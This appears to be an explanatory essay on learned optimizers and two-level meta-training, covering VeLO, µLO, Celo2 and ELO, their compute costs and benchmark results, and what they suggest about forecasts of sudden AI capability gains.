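# The track record of learned optimizers and self-modifying networks as a forecasting signal

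## Two-level training and the question it poses for forecasts

Two-level training is a family of machine-learning methods in which an inner process learns a task and an outer process searches for a better way to learn it. The outer process may tune a single setting, such as how much the model changes after each mistake, or it may produce a whole learning procedure that no human wrote. Two-level training is also called meta-learning, learning to learn, or bi-level optimization. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) traces the search for better learning rules back to the 1990s.

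These methods interest AI forecasters because most of today's systems came from ordinary training, in which engineers design the learning procedure and computers run it at enormous scale. If machines that learn how to learn overtook that approach, would there be a discontinuity, meaning a sudden gain in capability that would have taken several years at the earlier rate?

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen describes evolution as a slow outer process that built a much faster inner learner, the brain. Some forecasters expect AI to make a jump like the one humans made, but Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human jump had causes that AI development lacks. Nobody can rerun evolution under different conditions, so the comparison has to be tested on attempts to build machine learners the same way,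 with an outer training process that produces an inner learner.

### Ordinary training

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training improves the weights against a loss, a single number for how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. A language model's loss, for example, is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

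$$w_{t+1} = w_t - a\,g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the vector of weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is the gradient at that point, and $a$ is the step size, which many papers call the learning rate. Each gradient usually comes from a small random batch of data, so $g_t$ is a noisy estimate.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), is more elaborate than the formula above. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. As a result, a weight moves steadily if its gradients keep pointing the same way and hardly moves if they keep changing sign. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts Adam among the most commonly used optimizers in deep learning. Kingma and Ba said its settings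 typically need little tuning. Even so, somebody must choose the overall step size, and Wu, Ren and colleagues note in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) that choosing it well can matter a good deal.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication, in a training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4's as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The true record is probably higher. A speculative forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for newer models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. A method that displaced ordinary training would have to outperform a single large run using that much compute.

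### The inner loop and the outer loop

The inner loop is the ordinary learning process just described: one model, one task, some number of steps $T$. The outer loop changes how the inner loop learns and judges each change by how well the inner loop then does. To write this down, replace the fixed formula for the weight change with an update rule $U$ that has adjustable numbers of its own, the meta-parameters $\theta$:

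$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(g_t;\theta)$$

If $\theta$ is only a step size, this is gradient descent again. If $U$ is a small neural network and $\theta$ its weights, then $U$ is a learned optimizer. The two-level objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}\left[\,L_\tau\big(w_T(\theta,\tau)\big)\right]$$

A model trains for $T$ steps on a task $\tau$, drawn at random from a collection $p$, using the rule that $\theta$ defines. Its loss at the end is $L_\tau$, and the best $\theta$ gives the lowest average final loss over the collection. The search for this $\theta$ is called meta-training, and each inner run that the outer loop scores is called an unroll. Some researchers score the average loss during the run instead of the final loss, or use data that the model did not train on, which produces different optimizers.

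The collection of tasks serves the same purpose as a dataset in ordinary training. Each data point is a whole task with a training run attached, rather than a sentence or a picture, so it takes more computation to use. Tasks are also harder to collect. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) note in *VeLO*, which describes their large learned optimizer, that there is no standard or automated way to gather them from the internet.

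### Why the outer loop is hard to train

Each score the outer loop uses requires an inner training run. Wu and colleagues note that the outer loop can need thousands of updates, each of which unrolls the entire inner run, so meta-training can take thousands of times as much compute as the training it is meant to improve. If Grok 4's entire training compute were divided among a thousand full unrolls, each would get only 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

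Steven Byrnes bases a general argument on this compute requirement in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Byrnes writes that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to design, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, in his account, take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles that people can work out for themselves. The compute requirement is hard to dispute. It is less clear whether human designers have already found most of what is worth finding, and attempts to discover learning algorithms by automated search provide direct evidence on that question.

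Cost would be less of an obstacle if each unroll gave a clear signal about how to change $\theta$. Often it does not. The meta-parameters act at every step, and a small change at step 1 passes through all the steps that follow. For the simplest case, learning a step size $\theta$, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, derive the gradient of the final loss:

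$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\theta} = \Big\langle g_T,\; -\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\theta H_j)\Big)g_i\Big\rangle$$

$H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step $j$, which measures its curvature, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each factor $I-\theta H_j$ describes how a small change in the weights at one step affects the weights at the next. The factors are multiplied together, so their effects compound. If every factor stretches a change in some direction to 1.1 times its length, 100 of them stretch it nearly 14,000 times, and if every factor shrinks it to 0.9 of its length, less than a thirty-thousandth remains. Researchers call these two problems exploding and vanishing gradients.

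Even in a problem with a single weight $x$, a small change in an outer setting such as the step size can change the final loss by many orders of magnitude. If the loss is $x^2/2$, the gradient is $x$, so each step of size $a$ multiplies $x$ by $1-a$. Starting from $x=1$, the loss after 100 steps is $(1-a)^{200}/2$. The ideal step size, 1, reaches the minimum in one step. At $a=1.9$ every step overshoots, but each overshoot is a tenth smaller than the last, and the final loss is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. At $a=2.1$ each overshoot is a tenth larger than the last, and the final loss is about 9.5 × 10⁷, which is 17 orders of magnitude higher.

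The outer gradient is no better behaved. It equals $-100(1-a)^{199}$, which is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at $a=1.9$ and 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at $a=2.1$. Both values are correct, but neither is useful for updating $a$. If the outer loop changed $a$ by 0.01 times this gradient, it would move $a$ by less than a billionth from 1.9 and by 170 million from 2.1.

Real networks behave in much the same way. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, varying the step size only between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and holding all randomness fixed. The runs began alike and ended in drastically different models. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment with a learned optimizer on handwritten digits. The outer loss was smooth for short unrolls and jagged in places for long ones. Many directions through the space of meta-parameters stayed flat, and the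 researchers picked one direction out of ten candidates to show the problem. The flat directions are only partly reassuring, because the researchers also observed that optimization tends to move towards the unstable regions.

Even when an inner run converges steadily to a single solution, the error in the derivative can still grow before it falls. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) studies runs in which the distance to the solution after each step is at most $\rho$ times what it was before, with $\rho<1$. The paper's bound on the derivative error contains a term proportional to $k\rho^{k-1}$ after $k$ steps. With $\rho=0.99$, that term rises for about 100 steps, to about 37 times its initial size.

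### Truncation and evolution strategies

One remedy is truncation, which cuts the inner run into short stretches and updates $\theta$ after each. In the one-weight example, stopping after two steps gives losses of 0.33 at $a=1.9$ and 0.73 at $a=2.1$, a difference that an outer loop can handle. Truncation also saves memory. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, works backwards from the final loss, so the computer must store or recompute the model's state at every step. For a model with a billion weights at two bytes each, storing the weights for 10,000 steps would take 20 terabytes.

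Scoring the inner training run early biases the outer loop, since what helps after 100 steps may hurt after 100,000. Wu and colleagues explain the mechanism with a loss shaped like a long valley with steep sides. Noise in the gradients keeps the weights bouncing from side to side. A smaller step size damps the bouncing and lowers the loss immediately, but it makes progress along the valley floor very slow. An early score includes the immediate gain but misses the later harm from slow progress. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature, so it doesn't arise in the one-weight example, where a step size of 1 is best over any horizon. Most neural network training has both. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, outer loops that looked 100 steps ahead chose step sizes too small by several orders of magnitude.

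Metz and colleagues saw the same thing in 2018 when they set an outer loop to learn Adam's step size for a small network. They started the step size close to its best value, but with severe truncation the outer loop moved it away and made the results worse. The summed truncated gradients were anti-correlated with the true gradient. Stretches of 1,000 steps or more did much better but took correspondingly more computation. Which part of the run gets cut also matters. Mehmood and colleagues show that leaving the *early* steps out of the derivative calculation reduces both the error they describe and the memory needed. However, this relies on the inner run settling towards one solution, which is not guaranteed when training large networks.

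Evolution strategies, or ES, avoid differentiating through the inner run altogether. The outer loop makes $N$ slightly altered copies of $\theta$, adding random noise $\epsilon_i$ of spread $\sigma$ to each, runs the inner loop with every copy, and weights each alteration by the loss that resulted:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i\,L(\theta+\epsilon_i)$$

Stepping against $\hat g$ moves $\theta$ away from alterations that did badly. The formula contains no product of matrices, so the estimate can't explode unless the loss does. Averaging also smooths the jagged outer loss. In the one-weight example with $\sigma=0.1$, about one in six altered copies of $a=1.9$ would land above 2 and diverge, which would push the outer loop back towards safer values. However, the loss in that example has no upper limit, so the estimates would vary wildly unless the experimenter capped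 it.

ES requires repeated runs. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) compares the computing resources needed for one outer update. Below, $K$ is the length of a truncated stretch, $F$ is the compute needed to carry out one inner step, $B$ is the compute needed to work backwards through that step, $S$ is the size of the inner model's state, and $P$ is the number of meta-parameters.

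| Method | Compute | Memory | Truncation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, full run | T(F+B) | TS | No |
| Backpropagation, truncated | K(F+B) | KS | Yes |
| ES, full run | NTF | NS | No |
| ES, truncated | NKF | NS | Yes |
| Persistent ES | NKF | N(S+P) | No |

Persistent ES, which Vicol and colleagues proposed, works on short stretches but removes the bias by carrying each copy's accumulated noise forward from one stretch to the next. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) reports a later test on a learned optimizer, using a two-layer network and small pictures of clothing. In that test, truncated ES failed because of bias, persistent ES did poorly because its estimates were too noisy, and a variant called ES-Single did much better. Metz and colleagues noted in 2021 that all ES methods also get worse as the number of meta-parameters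 grows, which limits how elaborate an update rule they can train.

Still, the remedies can work. Metz and colleagues found in 2018 that backpropagation's gradient estimates were about five orders of magnitude less variable than those of ES at the start of meta-training and about twenty orders more variable by the end. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less variable at the time. The resulting optimizer, a network of about a thousand weights, trained small image classifiers in less wall-clock time than a tuned Adam, though they had meta-trained it for that kind of classifier.

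### Judging an attempt

Meta-training uses compute before the first useful run, so the fair comparison is with the single large run that the same compute would have allowed. VeLO's meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). The usual defence is amortization, meaning that savings on many later runs make up for the compute spent at the start. Rezk and colleagues point out that this defence holds only for new tasks, because meta-training has already produced good solutions to the old ones. The defence therefore depends on the optimizer transferring to unfamiliar data. It must also transfer to larger models and longer runs, since few people have enough compute to meta-train on thousands of full-size runs.

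A reported speed-up also depends on the baseline. Rezk and colleagues note that different hand-designed optimizers win on different tasks, and a comparison that tunes one optimizer but not the other can mislead. Wu and colleagues' short-horizon outer loops did much worse than a single fixed step size tuned by hand. Current use is also evidence. Anyone who pays for training has good reason to adopt a rule that saves compute, so a method that few people use years after its publication has probably fallen short on cost, transfer or its margin over the baseline. This inference is weaker for the leading AI companies, because they keep much of their training procedure secret.

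## VeLO: the largest attempt to train a general optimizer

Six years before VeLO, *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced the hand-written update formula with a small LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that keeps a running memory as it processes a sequence. Each weight in the model had its own copy of the LSTM, which processed that weight's gradients one after another and output the changes to the weight. The copies shared the same meta-parameters and differed only in their memories, so two layers of 20 units were enough to handle tens of thousands of weights.

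Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained one such optimizer on 100-step runs of a tiny classifier of handwritten digits. On new runs it beat Adam and three other optimizers, all with tuned step sizes. It still beat them when the classifier had twice as many units, or a second layer. But it no longer worked well when the classifier's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, was changed from a smooth curve called the sigmoid to a kinked line called ReLU. This was a serious limitation because ReLU is one of the most common activation functions.

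An obvious response is to meta-train on many more kinds of task. Metz and colleagues at Google took this furthest with VeLO (versatile learned optimizer), released in 2022. They used about a thousand times as many tasks and about a hundred times as much compute as in their earlier work.

### How VeLO changes a weight

An optimizer has to update every weight at every step, so it must take little compute to run. But Metz and colleagues found that very small networks lack the capacity to do well on many tasks. VeLO therefore divides the work between two networks.

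The larger network is an LSTM with 512 units. It runs once per step for each tensor, meaning a block of weights such as the matrix that connects two layers. Its inputs are summary statistics, including the mean and variance of the weights, running averages of the gradients, whether the loss has been falling, and how much of the run remains. Its main output is the set of weights for the smaller network, which it mixes from a bank of sets fixed during meta-training. The smaller network has just two layers of four units and runs once for each individual weight, using that weight's gradient history. Metz and colleagues give the resulting update as

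$$\Delta p = 0.001\; d\; e^{0.001\,c}\,\lVert p\rVert_2$$

The small network outputs a separate $d$ for each weight, the LSTM sets a single number $c$ for the whole tensor, and $\lVert p\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the tensor's weights.

The LSTM receives the fraction of the run remaining, so meta-training could produce a step-size schedule that nobody had programmed. VeLO's steps grow quickly at the start of a run and shrink at the end, and the loss often drops sharply just before the finish. Step sizes for different tensors can differ by six orders of magnitude. The user only has to set the total number of steps.

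VeLO takes about 46 times as long as plain gradient descent to update each weight. The effect on total training time is usually much smaller, because computing the gradient usually takes much longer than applying it. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add about 2% to the training time of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, if each of 3,072 chips updated only its own share of the weights. In practice, the overhead ranged from minimal to about twice the training time, largely because in many programs every chip repeated the whole update.

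### Four weeks of meta-training

Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generated training tasks by randomly picking a type of model, a dataset and details such as depth, width and activation function. The model types included image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers. The program also distorted some tasks to add variety, for example by delaying the gradients for a few steps or rounding numbers more coarsely.

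The running times of these tasks varied by up to four orders of magnitude. Metz and colleagues trained another set of networks to predict how long a task would take, and used the predictions to favour fast tasks. This kept the compute for meta-training manageable, but restricted nearly all of it to tiny models. A fully connected image classifier, for instance, had at most 128 units in each layer.

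Metz and colleagues ran every inner training run to completion and scored VeLO only on the final training loss, which avoided short-horizon bias. They estimated the outer gradient with evolution strategies, testing altered copies of the optimizer in pairs that had opposite noise and the same data. They rescaled each task's gradient to length 1 before averaging so that tasks with large losses would not dominate.

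Training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, and the team changed settings along the way. The inner runs lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps at first. After about 17 days the team moved to larger tasks, because VeLO had begun to overfit to the small ones. When it then began to diverge on test tasks, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the batch size. In the last phase they raised the maximum run length to 200,000 steps. Metz and colleagues call the process "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated", and they could do only one full-scale run, so it is impossible to tell how much of VeLO's performance, good or bad, depended on these choices.

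### Google's own results

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO mainly on VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks they built, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. They ran VeLO once on each task, without tuning, and compared it with the best of about 15 Adam runs, each with a different fixed step size. On all 83 tasks, Adam needed more steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. It needed over four times as many on about half of the tasks and over 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a more elaborate variant of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks.

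The comparison with Adam overstates VeLO's advantage, because Adam with a fixed step size can need many steps to match a loss that VeLO reaches by shrinking its steps at the end. The appendix also uses a stronger baseline, the best of several optimizers, including versions of Adam that shrink their step size over time. VeLO's median speedup is 3.25 against fixed-step Adam and 2.18 against the stronger baseline. These figures appear to cover an extended set of 109 tasks, with harder ones added. At the fifth percentile, VeLO's speedup is 0.03 or less, meaning the baseline reached VeLO's final loss in about 3% of the steps or fewer.

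VeLO transferred to some models far larger than most of its training tasks. Metz and colleagues tested it on six workloads from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes machine-learning benchmarks. On five, its training loss matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs with different settings. It also performed about as well as Adam on mid-sized image models for which specialists had spent more than a year tuning Adam by hand.

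### Where VeLO failed

VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights. The largest test was a language model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Training with VeLO was unstable, and it did worse at every step than Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, even though Adafactor was untuned and had a quarter as much data per step. Very few of VeLO's meta-training tasks used models with even 25 million weights.

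VeLO also performed poorly on long runs. On a model that predicts the chemical properties of materials, it did far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs. Users can partly avoid this problem by combining the gradients from several batches into one step, which keeps the number of steps low.

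Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, though meta-training had included no such tasks. They used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With one standard reinforcement learning method, the robot walked but earned much less reward than when it was trained with Adam. With another method, it only stood still.

VeLO also failed on models that had already had some training. All of its meta-training runs began from random weights. When Metz and colleagues used it to continue a run begun with Adam, the loss jumped immediately. This is a serious drawback because developers routinely train existing models further on new data.

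All these tasks differed from those used to meta-train VeLO. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found the same problem with ReLU networks, so the extra scale widened the range of tasks on which a learned optimizer worked but did not remove its limits.

### VeLO as a trainer of optimizers

If a learned optimizer could meta-train a better successor, and that successor could do the same, progress might speed up with each generation. Metz and colleagues tested the first step by replacing Adam with VeLO in the outer loop.

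In small experiments, VeLO could sometimes train other learned optimizers. The first tests used simple optimizers, each meant for a single task. When evolution strategies supplied the outer gradients, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two of three cases and diverged in the third, and it did not outperform a heavily tuned NAdamW. With gradients from backpropagation, it matched or beat Adam in all five cases, although the runs were less stable.

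Metz and colleagues then used about 4,000 machines to repeat VeLO's meta-training with VeLO as the outer optimizer. The loss fell at first, but the run diverged after about 500 updates. VeLO did better at training an older kind of learned optimizer, which was still improving when the three-day run ended. The runs were too expensive to repeat carefully, and the team concluded that "the goal of self-improving optimizers is currently out of reach".

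### An independent test

A year later, Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads: classifying photographs (ImageNet), predicting properties of molecules (OGBG), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI) and predicting ad clicks (Criteo). They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, which should have been easier to beat than optimizers tuned for each workload.

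After a fixed number of steps, Rezk and colleagues measured the loss (lower is better) on the training data and on validation data, which the model had not trained on.

| Optimizer | ImageNet, training | ImageNet, validation | OGBG, training | OGBG, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 0.105 | 1.50 | 0.0153 | 0.0522 |
| Adam | 0.047 | 1.94 | 0.0165 | 0.0515 |
| NAdamW | 0.047 | 1.63 | 0.0197 | 0.0483 |
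| Nesterov momentum | 0.251 | 1.70 | 0.0331 | 0.0462 |

VeLO had the lowest training loss on OGBG, but its validation loss there was the highest of any optimizer tested. On ImageNet it had the lowest validation loss, though its training loss was more than twice Adam's. The gaps on Criteo and FastMRI were small, and VeLO did not have the lowest training loss on either.

Rezk and colleagues also timed how long each optimizer took to reach a target. Adam reached the training target within the time limit on all four workloads, while VeLO did so only on OGBG, where it took 13,215 seconds compared with Adam's 9,277. However, VeLO reached three of the validation targets and Adam reached one. They suggest that VeLO benefited from being worse at minimizing the training loss. Several of these models overfit if they train for too long, and because VeLO took more time per step on some workloads, it completed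 fewer steps before time ran out.

Finally, Rezk and colleagues varied the run length that they gave VeLO as an input. With the full number of steps, VeLO reached the training target on OGBG but not on Criteo, and with 75% of that number, it reached the target on Criteo but not on OGBG. They conclude that VeLO has a setting that needs tuning. This fairly corrects the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, but it isn't a disadvantage compared with Adam, whose usual schedules also depend on the planned run length. Rezk and colleagues had themselves set Adam's schedule to finish early.

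### Why the two evaluations disagree

The ImageNet results seem to contradict each other directly. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched the best Adam run on training loss but did substantially worse on validation data. Rezk and colleagues found the opposite on both measures.

The difference probably lies in how each group set up Adam. Metz and colleagues used a range of settings recommended by the MLCommons organizers, which Rezk and colleagues say suited validation performance. All of these settings included weight decay, which keeps the weights small and often improves results on new data but raises training loss. Rezk and colleagues' default Adam had no weight decay, so it could drive the training loss very low, and it beat VeLO on that measure. On ImageNet, they also ran a baseline tuned for validation performance. Its training loss was 0.554, about five times VeLO's, but it classified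 77.4% of the validation images correctly, compared with 72.9% for VeLO.

The OGBG results are easier to reconcile. In Google's test, VeLO's training loss ranked near the middle of 20 Adam runs. If half of a reasonable set of Adam settings do worse than VeLO, it is not surprising that VeLO beat a single default setting.

The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining gap. The figures of 4 and 16 times come from VeLOdrome, which consists of small models similar to those in meta-training. Those figures also count only steps, whereas Rezk and colleagues measured time as well. On their hardware, a VeLO step took about 39% longer than a NAdamW step on Criteo, but the overhead on OGBG was negligible.

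Rezk and colleagues tested only four workloads with a few runs each, which is too little to settle how good an optimizer is in general. Their view that these workloads were close to VeLO's meta-training tasks is also disputable, since those tasks included no models of molecules. But a user deciding whether to adopt VeLO would care most about unfamiliar, full-sized tasks, and on those neither group found a consistent advantage over a well-chosen version of Adam. VeLO's large speedups are real, but they come mainly from tests on small models and comparisons with weaker baselines.

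### The cost in FLOP

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that VeLO's meta-training used about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Metz and colleagues report only the chip time, about 4,000 TPU-months. Converting this to compute means multiplying the chip time in seconds by the chips' peak speed and by their utilization, the fraction of that speed they actually achieved.

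Four thousand TPU-months is about 1.05 × 10¹⁰ seconds. Metz and colleagues used three generations of TPU but do not name them. Google's second, third and fourth generations have peak speeds of roughly 45, 123 and 275 trillion FLOP per second. The chips' matrix units provide nearly all of this speed, and Metz and colleagues report that utilization of these units was below 10%. For comparison, GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

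| If every chip were | FLOP at full speed | Multiple of GPT-3 | FLOP at 10% | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 4.7 × 10²³ | 1.5 | 4.7 × 10²² | 0.15 |
| TPU v3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.4 |
| TPU v4 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.9 |

VeLO's meta-training took less compute than GPT-3's training, and perhaps less than half as much, when both totals count only the operations the chips performed. A figure of ten times GPT-3's compute is close to what the fastest chips could have done at full speed, so it isn't comparable with GPT-3's total. Grok 4's training run used at least 1,700 times as much compute as VeLO's meta-training.

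The method itself contributed to the low utilization, because TPUs are built for large calculations and meta-training consists of a huge number of small ones. Training a single large model might have reached 40% utilization on the same chips, which would have yielded several times as much computation. But much of the cluster consisted of otherwise idle chips in data centres around the world, linked by ordinary network connections. These chips could work on thousands of separate small tasks but would have been poorly suited to training one large model, so Google gave up less by using them than the raw chip time suggests.

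### VeLO in 2026

Google published VeLO's code and weights, but Janson, Thérien and colleagues, who built the PyLO software library to make learned optimizers easier to use, describe VeLO as still largely inaccessible to most of the field. One reason they give is that it depends on JAX, a Google programming framework, while about 70% of machine-learning developers use PyTorch. VeLO also does badly on the large models where savings would matter most, so inconvenience can't be the whole explanation for its limited use.

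Researchers still compare new learned optimizers with VeLO. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) includes it among its baselines. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) calls large-scale meta-training crucial for broader transfer, but reports experiments on only four tiny image tasks for lack of compute. By contrast, Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours, and in their tests it outperformed VeLO on larger models.

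## Learned optimizers trained for a few GPU-hours

Celo2's meta-training took about 650,000 times less chip time than VeLO's, though on different chips. Celo2 could still do better than VeLO on large models, partly because its designers gave the outer loop less to learn. VeLO's networks had to learn how large each update should be for any model at any point in a run, and what they learned worked poorly outside the model sizes and run lengths used in meta-training. Newer learned optimizers use hand-designed rules for more of these decisions, starting with how the update depends on a model's width.

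### Adjusting updates to a model's width

The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. Training tends to change the weights in directions that line up with the inputs, so the effects accumulate instead of cancelling. If the inputs are around 1 and every weight changes by 0.001, the sum can change by about 1 in a layer with 1,024 inputs per unit and by about 8 in a layer with 8,192. Weight changes that suit a narrow model can therefore be far too large for a wide one.

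Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *μLO*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, correct for this by dividing the learned update in each hidden layer by $n$, the number of inputs per unit:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{1}{n}\,U(g_t;\theta)$$

The rules also adjust the random starting weights and the scale of the output layer. They extend µP, a scheme that Greg Yang and colleagues developed for hand-designed optimizers.

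Thérien and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer, µLO, for 100 GPU-hours on 1,000-step runs of simple image classifiers up to 1,024 units wide. It then successfully trained classifiers up to 8,192 units wide, as well as language models and vision transformers up to 3,072 wide. An optimizer with the same architecture and meta-training compute, but without µP, the rule µLO uses to adjust for network width, diverged on classifiers wider than 2,048, even on the dataset used in its meta-training. µLO also worked on models about five times deeper and runs 25 times longer than those in meta-training, which the theory behind µP does not explain.

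On the widest models, µLO had an average rank of 1.6 among six optimizers after 5,000 steps. Adam with the same kind of width adjustment averaged 2.6, and AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers use, averaged 3.8. Width-adjusted Adam is the fairer comparison, because the researchers tuned AdamW at a width of 1,024 and did not retune it for wider models.

µLO did much worse in longer tests by Janson, Thérien and colleagues, in *PyLO*. On a vision transformer, it diverged after 65,000 of 150,000 steps, and its accuracy peaked at 62%, compared with 77% for Adam and 78% for VeLO. On a language model with 355 million weights, its final loss was 3.18, against 2.91 for Adam and 2.89 for VeLO. When Janson and colleagues added an ordinary hand-designed schedule that gradually shrinks the steps, µLO completed the vision run and reached 71%. Its meta-training had covered only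 1,000 steps, too few to learn how step sizes should change over a long run.

### Celo2 and Muon

*Celo* (2025), Celo2's predecessor, took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train and learned a step-size schedule along with its update rule. Moudgil and colleagues attribute Celo's failure on large models to the learned schedule. In Celo2 they let the user set the step size and its schedule, and they also took a component from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024.

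Adam rescales each weight's update separately, whereas Muon works on a layer's whole matrix of weights. A gradient matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and an ordinary update mostly follows the strong ones. Muon averages recent gradients and then rescales the average so that all its directions have roughly equal strength. This is called orthogonalization. Computing it exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. In the version that Celo2 uses, each round changes a direction's strength $s$ to

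$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

After five rounds, a direction that started at 0.1 and one that started at 1 are both at about 0.7.

Celo2's learned part is a network with two layers of eight units. For each weight, it takes in the weight's current value, its gradient and several running averages of past gradients, and outputs one number. Celo2 orthogonalizes the resulting matrix, divides it by its root-mean-square size, and applies it with the user's step size $\eta_t$ and weight decay $\lambda$:

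$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{rms}(\Delta)} + \lambda w_t\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the orthogonalized output. Dividing by its size lets the network control only the direction of the update, so it can't take steps that are too large for an unfamiliar model. In language models, Adam still updates the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on four image-classification tasks, using images shrunk to 8×8 pixels and training runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, which they describe as a million times larger than the meta-training tasks. Training was stable, and Celo2 outperformed both AdamW and VeLO. On a vision transformer trained for 50,000 steps, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. It also roughly matched AdamW at reinforcement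 learning on three Atari games, where VeLO stopped improving early.

Celo2 transfers much better than VeLO did, but it requires tuning that VeLO was meant to make unnecessary. For the language models, Moudgil and colleagues searched over seven step sizes and three levels of weight decay. On a model with a billion weights, a single trial run can take far more compute than Celo2's entire meta-training.

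### Longer runs and an expert to copy

Meta-training normally starts every inner run from random weights, so the optimizer keeps training on the first few hundred steps long after it handles them well, and rarely trains on the later steps where it tends to fail. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning* (ELO), a method that Xiaolong Huang and colleagues published in 2026, addresses this by saving the inner model at its lowest loss, just before it stalled or diverged. The next inner run resumes from that state with 80% probability, and repeated resumption can join short stretches into very long runs. In one experiment, raising this probability from 10% to 90% raised the latest step reached from about 5,000 to 91,000.

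An untrained optimizer does badly from these difficult starting points, and the outer gradients become too noisy to use. ELO therefore has the optimizer imitate an established one at first. At each step both propose new weights, and the inner model moves to a mixture:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,w^{\text{expert}}_{t+1} + \alpha\,w^{\text{learned}}_{t+1}$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, the outer loop's objective shifts from matching the direction and size of the expert's updates to lowering the task's loss. By the end, the learned optimizer's updates can differ from the expert's. Resuming runs without an expert made meta-training unstable. Imitation alone helped substantially, and combining it with resumed runs worked best.

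*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* applies the method to Celo2, with Muon as the expert, and to a simpler per-weight network without orthogonalization, with Adam as the expert. Each took less than seven GPU-hours to train. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of two image models trained with these optimizers.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
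| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Simple network | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Simple network with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

ELO raised the simple network's accuracy on the vision transformer by 43 percentage points while adding about an hour to its meta-training. The method of meta-training can evidently matter far more than the amount. ELO improved Celo2 only slightly. These image tests did not include Muon.

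In the language-model tests, Celo2 with ELO had a lower loss than Muon on models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. The researchers acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and they suggest adding width rules like µLO's.

### Reweighting past gradients

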